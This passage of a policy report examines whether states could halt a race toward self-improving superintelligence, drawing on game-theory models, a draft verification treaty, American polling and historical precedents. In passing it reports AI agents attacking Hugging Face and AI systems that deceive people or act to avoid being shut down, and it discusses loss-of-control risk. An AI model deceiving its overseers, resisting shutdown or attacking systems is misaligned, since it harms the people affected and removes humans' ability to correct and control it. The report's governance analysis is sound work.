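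Suppose capability and safety have equal weight, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If two teams think a rival's success is only half as bad as a disaster, the risk falls to zero. But if they think it is just as bad and know each other's capabilities, the risk is 67%, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

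That last result is a problem for supporters of inspection, since inspectors checking on a halt could also reveal how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Their model explains why competitors neglect safety better than it explains when they would stop, because in it a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating under the assumptions used to justify it. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Under these assumptions, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leading state's data centres before the project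 was complete. A system able to defeat a great power could also overwhelm its own makers if they lost control of it, and progress fast enough to produce such an advantage would leave little time to develop controls. Even a system that stayed under control could let a handful of people end democracy at home.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if its rival does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that is just over 11% confident its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because the illustration values racing alone at a fifth of mutual restraint, which advocates of racing would dispute.

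Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows why a state that accepts the danger may still build a superintelligence. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. To change that decision, an agreement would have to persuade the United States that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

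Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear bent on racing for superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to get there first could prompt China to start racing. They also point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is.

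Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reach a similar dividing line with a different choice of options. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare ordinary development with a faster, riskier kind. Let *A* be the payoff for getting there first, *B* the payoff for coming second, *c* the shared cost of the risky approach and *x* the chance that a cautious state still beats a hasty one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

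(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust problem if the cost is larger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues then let the states choose repeatedly until one of them develops artificial general intelligence. Each state can now punish the other for speeding up, and both have steady profits from ordinary AI to protect. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, these incentives can sustain caution while the breakthrough is unlikely in any given round. As it becomes more likely, future profits count for less and the threat of punishment weakens. Governments that wait for clearer evidence of the danger may therefore find restraint harder to maintain.

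### The self-interested moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes the most explicit argument that states could choose to stop for selfish reasons. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses runs no such risk.

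The outcome depends on four quantities:

- the gap between the two states' capabilities;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measured against the value of a safe victory, so that *C* = 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good;
- the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, *σ*. When it is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

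For equally capable states, their formulas reduce to two conditions, in which *B* = 0.15/*σ* stands for the boost a state gets from racing. A joint pause holds if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))/0.3 − 1

and a state pauses even when its rival races if

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1)/0.3 − 1.

The table applies these conditions to the three settings that the paper plots.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | A joint pause holds from | A state pauses even if its rival races from |
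|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* ≈ 1.6 | *C* ≈ 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* ≈ 0.8 | *C* ≈ 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* ≈ 0.8 | *C* ≈ 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think the catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, a range Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9 ("Trust"), the states may end up racing or pausing. Above 8.9 ("Safe Harmony"), each state pauses regardless of what the other does. A smaller prize or more uncertainty about winning makes a pause easier to sustain.

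Unequal states can end up in "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. This happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice and the other settings match the top row. It is a bad result for a democracy that leads in AI, because its government could be frightened enough to stop while its rival treats the pause as an opportunity.

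The paper shows that a moratorium can be in a state's self-interest, but not that states are close to choosing one. The result also depends on a generous definition of a pause. When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and collects the prize, with no risk of catastrophe. A pausing state can also beat a racing one of equal capability, which happens about 18% of the time in the top row. The model therefore assumes that pausing solves the safety problem. A halt that only preserved the status quo, or ended before anyone had solved alignment, would be worth less.

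The evidence that governments' fear is growing is also weak. Roussel and colleagues cite some of the same 2023 events as Barnett, along with opinion polls, new government AI safety institutes and an open letter from that year with more than 30,000 signatures. These show concern, but none stopped a training run. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that published the letter.

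The paper acknowledges several simplifications. Its model has only two states, each state chooses only once, and the race ends as soon as one succeeds. According to the paper, adding more states would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### What a verified halt would involve

Trust between governments usually depends on being able to check what the other side is doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, describes in detail how this could work. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people could keep using existing AI.

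The treaty would limit how many basic arithmetic calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), a training run can use. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would immediately rule out runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

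To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that can make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to these facilities to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of these inspections.

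Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. At that rate, a training run small enough to escape monitoring could match today's largest permitted run in a little over four years. If the computing power needed fell tenfold each year, a rate Cunningham and colleagues also list, it would take two years. The treaty would therefore ban work that advances general AI or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

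The drafters propose that countries start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political will grows. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. The United States and China would have to bring other countries in, because the drafters estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both did.

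A slow start would be a particular problem for controlling self-improvement. The draft mainly controls training because it assumes that the halt comes before AI can do much of the research itself. Once AI can do that, governments would also have to control how people use it, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. Claude is doing a growing share of Anthropic's research, which suggests that this point may not be far off. A treaty that capped new training runs but still allowed such systems to be used to improve algorithms would rely heavily on the research ban, the part hardest for inspectors to check.

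### Whether states would accept it

The Internet Governance Project (IGP, 2026), a group that studies digital policy, considers a global pause unworkable. In response to Anthropic's June 2026 essay, which called for the option of slowing down, it repeated an argument it had made in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. It argues that a moratorium would need every government and computer firm to comply. The United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would be unlikely to trust one another and would not want foreigners to inspect their most advanced technology. Each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and nobody could force a large state to comply even after catching it cheating.

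IGP bases this partly on its campaign for a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that getting rival states to commit was harder than knowing what to do. It also warns that an effective pause would mean surveillance and control of computing around the world.

The November 2025 draft already addresses most of this. Scher and colleagues agree that the parties won't trust one another, so they reject voluntary declarations of chips. China would assume that the United States was hiding some, and the United States would assume the same of China. Each would instead rely on both its own intelligence services and the treaty's inspectors for verification. Scher and colleagues accept that inspection could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. They also accept the risk of authoritarian abuse, but think that a race carries a greater one,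 since a private company's superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign, but expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger.

The two sides disagree about incentives because they disagree about *p*. IGP disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system, so it sees little except punishment to keep a state from cheating. The drafters think even a 10% chance of extinction should make leaders act. If leaders believed the risk was that high and gave extinction enough weight, they would have no incentive to cheat, as in the worked example.

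IGP's doubts about inspection are harder to dismiss, because a state needs assurance however frightened it is. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology is not closely integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites and other intelligence can detect without on-site inspection. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

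Automated research could weaken their case as well. A data centre full of AI agents improving algorithms may look the same from the outside as one that serves customers. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see what the machines are doing, which is the kind of access states are least likely to grant.

Neither side has a good way to respond if the United States or China violates the treaty. Sanctions might restrain a small country, but for a superpower the main deterrent is the threat that the other will resume racing. That threat works only if the violation is discovered before the violator has a large lead. The drafters recognise that leaders may have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

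### What the models leave out

All these games treat a state as one actor with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that many people inside each country are playing games of their own, and mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections. A president who imposed a halt would face the fall in investment before the next election, while the benefit would be a disaster that never happened. If that made a joint halt worth 40 to the president instead of 50, the president would keep to it only if *p* were at least 0.6. Voters who punished inaction could lower the threshold.

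The models also take each government's belief about *p* as given. They can show what a government would do if it believed the danger was 60%, but they can't predict whether a serious accident or a warning from scientists would lead it to believe that. Voters' beliefs are easier to find out because pollsters have asked about them.

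## What polls and survey experiments show about public support

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and majorities support a pause when pollsters describe one. That support drops sharply when people can choose mandatory safety standards instead. In mid-2026, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues.

### How fast people think AI is moving

Several pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI in 2026, in slightly different words. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and let them answer that they weren't sure. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people how they felt about "the current pace", and YouGov (2026) asked about it twice within a month for *The Economist*. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked in September, and the Los Angeles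 Times reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a Fox News poll from January.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (RealClearPolling) | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
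| Blue Rose Research | March | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | – | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The majority is solid, but small differences between these polls mean little. YouGov's figure fell by six points in three weeks, and YouGov says only that the two questions were similar. Results also depend on whether people can say they aren't sure. In Pew's poll 16% did, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Among people who gave an opinion, about 75% thought AI was moving too fast in February and about 65% in September. The two polls differ too much to prove a fall, but they don't show a rise either, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between.

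Digital Today mentions a Politico survey in which only 44% thought AI was developing too fast, well below the other polls, including the 70% in a survey by Semafor and Gallup. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, which does not necessarily mean they thought it was developing too fast.

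People who think AI is moving too fast may still want it. In Blue Rose's poll, optimists about AI's future outnumbered pessimists by 44% to 41%. In an Ipsos poll from March, summarised in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42% must have agreed with both.

### Support for a pause

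The most detailed poll on a pause comes from an organisation that campaigns for one. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The same share thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, with "never" accounting for 30%.

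Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on online interviews with 2,000 adults, held between September 29 and October 5. The terms were explained before the questions, so respondents had heard more about self-improvement than most voters have. They read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and could design even better AI systems. They also read that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.

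Bryson Gillette also asked about self-improvement, and 64% considered "systems improving beyond human intervention" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The share was 75% among people who scored high on a test about what current AI can do, and 52% among those who scored low. This is some of the most direct evidence that Americans object to uncontrolled self-improvement, and it suggests that the objection doesn't come from ignorance about AI.

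However, respondents could support several policies at once. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and even regulating AI like ordinary software was more popular than an immediate pause.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, conducted the September 2026 poll on the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported, and 25% opposed, a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, here meaning AI that could surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. Among Republicans, 63% were in favour.

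In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report the results of Gallup's best-known question: 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind, and maintaining rules is a much smaller step than halting research. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

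Competition with China seems to persuade few voters to choose rapid AI development over careful development. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. That support may not extend to a halt that let China take the lead, because a country that develops AI carefully can still hope to win.

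Support for more government oversight can be lower than support for requiring proof of safety. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (Demand Progress, 2025) describes a 2025 poll for an advocacy group in which 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, and 57% wanted more government oversight even if it meant slower progress.

### How the alternatives change the answer

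Among the surveys, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) best explains these differences. The think tank surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10–11, 2026, and made them choose between pairs of policies. The margin of error was 4.2 points.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
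| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The temporary ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. By wide margins, voters preferred standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation. These results are consistent because most voters rank standards first, a temporary ban second and no regulation last. At least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards.

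The institute found the same pattern with local data centres. A ban had 57% support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but an identically worded ban had 38% support when the alternative was a data centre with safety requirements and job protections.

When a poll asks only whether people support a pause, they have to imagine the alternative, and many probably compare the pause with the present situation, which they dislike. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought too much. The 68% who supported the Sanders–Casar proposal may therefore include many who would have preferred standards had the poll offered them. The Sanders–Casar poll is good evidence that voters would accept a pause in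 place of inaction, but weak evidence that they want a pause most.

The survey also described the standards in a way that matters, as requiring companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. In effect, this offered voters continued development without the danger, so it is unsurprising that most chose it. But if self-improvement were already out of control, no company could meet such a standard, and enforcing it would mean stopping the work. The 66% who preferred standards did not necessarily reject a halt in that situation.

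Other answers in the survey suggest that many would accept a ban. About 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The first statement would also forbid a technology until someone shows that it is safe, yet almost four times as many people agreed with it as chose the temporary ban over standards. One reason is that people often agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they don't have to choose between policies. Another is that the ban would take effect immediately, while smarter-than-human AI may seem distant. In YouGov's poll from May 29 to June 1, 43% thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, and only 17% thought it was better.

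### Whether concern grows with capability

Barnett expected people to respond more strongly as AI became visibly more capable. Only questions repeated in the same words can test this, but Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on public opinion about AI is rare. The longest useful series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) repeats questions from an annual survey with Bentley University, and Quinnipiac repeated several questions it had asked in April 2025.

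YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. It repeated the question that November and in late 2024, when MarketingProfs reported the result. The Future of Life Institute quotes the figure for March 2025.

| Question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
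| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% | 37% (March) | – |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years (Gallup) | – | – | – | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55% |
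| AI will lead to fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | – | – | 56% | 70% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | – | – | 69% | 74% |

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. It has barely changed since, even though AI has become much more capable. By METR's measure, the tasks that leading models can handle became roughly 240 times as long between March 2024 and 2026. Pew's figure rose by one point between August 2024 and June 2026.

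The jump in 2023 fits Barnett's view, because it followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But scientists and campaigners were issuing prominent warnings in the same months, so the polls can't show whether people were reacting to the technology or to the warnings. YouGov (2023) found a similar jump in Britain, where the share naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose ten points that year. In the United States, fear of extinction had fallen about nine points by March 2025, while models kept improving. YouGov (2025) found that this fear rose again later that year.

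Pew's steady average also combines opposite trends by party. Republicans' concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while Democrats' concern grew. AI's capabilities can't explain this divergence, because both groups were looking at the same technology. The change of president from Biden to Trump may explain part of it. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%.

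The rise between 2025 and 2026 fits worries about jobs better than anything else in the table. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities grew by 14 points, more than the share expecting harm in daily life. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern was still rising among under-30s, while among older adults it had risen mainly in the first two years.

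The connection with jobs is only a correlation, and better AI could be making people fear for their jobs. Some of Quinnipiac's increase also comes from people forming an opinion for the first time, since the share with no opinion on harm in daily life fell from 18% to 11%. Gallup's figure for harm was still one point lower in 2026 than in 2023, before most of the progress in AI research.

Energy bills clearly matter to people, but no comparable series shows whether they drive the trend. In August 2025, 61% of 4,446 adults worried about the electricity AI needs and 71% worried about permanent job losses, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). In a Quinnipiac poll, 72% of those who opposed an AI data centre in their community cited electricity costs as a reason.

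The effect of serious incidents is also unclear. Pew and Quinnipiac both finished their 2026 interviews before the Hugging Face attack in July. Repeating Pew's question in 2027 would better test whether that summer's AI failures changed public opinion.

American opinion may not reflect opinion elsewhere. Pew Research Center found less concern about AI in many of the 24 other countries it surveyed. A treaty would need the support of several governments, and some of their voters may be less willing than Americans to accept its drawbacks.

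### What warnings do to opinion

Unlike polling trends, an experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events in the same month. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

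In a survey experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is encouraging for campaigners who fear that talk of extinction will distract people from bias or misinformation. But participants remained much more worried about the immediate harms, so warnings alone may not make catastrophe most people's main reason to want action. People might also react very differently to weeks of news about an AI system that nobody can shut down than to a headline in a survey.

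### Why approval is not political will

A voter can support a pause and still vote for a candidate who opposes it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all voters polled, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue, which leaves about 2% who thought it was likely and did name AI.

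Some people who seem indifferent may care but see no way to influence the outcome. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% expected superhuman AI to arrive and 23% expected something to prevent it. A truck driver in Minnesota who feared for his job told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Pollsters can also make AI look much more important by asking about it alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a Fox News poll considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Respondents didn't have to weigh AI against prices or health care, as voters must when they choose a candidate. *The Argument*'s ranking is therefore a better guide to what legislators will risk.

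Only a minority of Americans worry mainly about losing control of AI, the danger that would justify a halt. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked those people for their main reason, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% threats to accurate information, and 17% the difficulty of controlling AI. So about one adult in ten rated the risks as high mainly because AI is hard to control. In YouGov's poll from May 29 to June 1, 22% of Americans agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

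Public concern about AI competes with concern about other catastrophes. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. People have worried about nuclear war for decades, but it hasn't decided most elections.

Public knowledge of AI is also limited. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under half of respondents knew that AI can already deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. Teaching people these facts might strengthen support for a halt, since those who scored high on the survey's knowledge test were more worried. But people who considered themselves knowledgeable were often less worried. Among self-described advanced or expert users, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI.

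Hardly any of these questions mention what the person answering might lose from a halt. Gallup's respondents accepted slower development, but stopping frontier research might also reduce share prices and retirement savings. About half of adults now use chatbots, according to Pew, and many might expect a pause to take away tools they rely on, even if the law applied only to new training runs. Opponents of a halt would campaign on these losses, and nobody knows how much of the 64% or 68% support would remain afterward.

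Politicians may not expect much reward for acting, either. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the issue. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, and AI regulation divided Democrats and Republicans less than any other issue. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg center, sees this as an opportunity for whichever party can persuade voters that it has the right approach. But a politician who takes that opportunity has to build a reputation on AI from almost nothing and risks a fight with a rich industry.

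Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes likely Democratic presidential candidates who avoided endorsing Sanders's proposed pause, while midterm candidates of both parties were more willing to support a pause on data centres. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Data centres are an easier target because voters can see them and blame them for higher bills. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed a data centre in their community and 24% supported one.

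Opposition to data centers could slow self-improvement if it limited the supply of computing power. But opponents in Quinnipiac's poll objected to electricity costs, water use (cited by 64%) and noise (41%). A politician could address these complaints by moving the data center or making its owner pay for its own power, without stopping the AI research inside.

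## How democracies have responded to earlier dangerous technologies

Democracies have stopped dangerous technologies before, sometimes within weeks. They acted fastest when an official already controlled the money or the licences, and their measures lasted longest when few people lost much by complying. Public support helped but was rarely enough on its own, and concern after a disaster often faded before preventive measures were complete.

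### Gain-of-function research

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. A U.S. federal advisory board wanted the teams to leave some details out of their papers. As Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts, that compromise failed, and the board had to choose between full publication and none. Both papers appeared in 2012. The U.S. government's first policy on such work covered only influenza, according to Evans and Muldoon (2021).

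In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In October, about four months after the first of these scares, the government took the broader step of halting funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and went back to reviewing proposals case by case.

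COVID-19 was a far bigger warning, though nobody has established whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, expert institutions and mainstream media quickly dismissed that possibility as a baseless and even racist conspiracy theory. The question became partisan, which made it harder to agree on new rules. President Trump ordered a crackdown in May 2025, and the detailed policy came out in July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began.

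According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the US government will no longer fund research, at home or abroad, that seeks certain dangerous results, such as a more transmissible pathogen, or has a substantial risk of producing them. Borderline projects can still get money after an independent body reviews them. Institutions that break the rules may lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and notes that it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as re-creating the 1918 flu virus. Purely computational work remains largely exempt.

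These rules strongly constrain anyone who depends on federal grants, but they mostly do not apply to laboratories that rely on private or foreign money.

### Human cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred the use of federal money to clone human beings. Nineteen European countries signed a protocol against human cloning the following January, and it took effect in 2001. When a British court found a gap in the country's law that November, Parliament closed it in under three weeks.

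The US Congress never banned the cloning of babies, although almost none of its members defended it. The House passed bills in 2001 and 2003 that would also have banned cloning embryos for medical research, but the Senate passed neither. The United States still has only state bans and limits on funding. A ban on automated AI research could fail for the same reason if legislators agree on the danger but disagree about which useful work to forbid along with it.

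Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, though a company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have created one. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the law, because cloning often fails or produces sick animals, and no industry was waiting to sell it.

### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign for this freeze grew out of fear about new missiles and worsening relations between the superpowers, not out of an accident. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to support it. Polls commonly found that around 70% of Americans supported a freeze, and polls now find roughly the same level of support for a pause on advanced AI.

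The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, but it had no legal force and the Senate set it aside. President Reagan opposed a freeze, and in 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported one. The freeze campaign, which American AI activists took as a model in 2026, had public approval but not enough political will behind it to bring about a freeze.

Three years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the freeze movement contributed. It pressured Reagan to negotiate, but Gorbachev's rise to power and the Soviet Union's economic troubles also mattered a great deal. The treaty let inspectors visit missile bases and watch the gates of one factory in each country. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing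 Russia of cheating.

### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

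Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, which shows that governments can act on a danger that experts still dispute. However, the cost of being wrong was modest. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years but backed international limits in 1986, and the industry expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

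Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. Compliance is unusually easy to check because CFCs end up in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. This kind of monitoring would not work for AI, because air sampling can't detect a secret training run.

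### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered improvements in training, control rooms and emergency planning. Congress did not ban nuclear power, and utilities continued to finish plants they had already begun.

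American utilities stopped ordering new reactors after the Three Mile Island accident, but rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already begun to reduce orders. The political response to the accident was therefore only part of the reason nuclear power stopped expanding.

Sweden went further, and after a referendum in 1980 its parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010. In 2010, ten of the country's twelve reactors were still running, and parliament voted to allow replacements. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 for economic reasons. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy its electricity for data centres if the owner restarted it.

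### What the cases have in common

| Case | Warning | Time to binding action | Who stood to lose | Could anyone check compliance? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Laboratory accidents | About 4 months | A small number of laboratories | Yes, for federal grants | 3 years |
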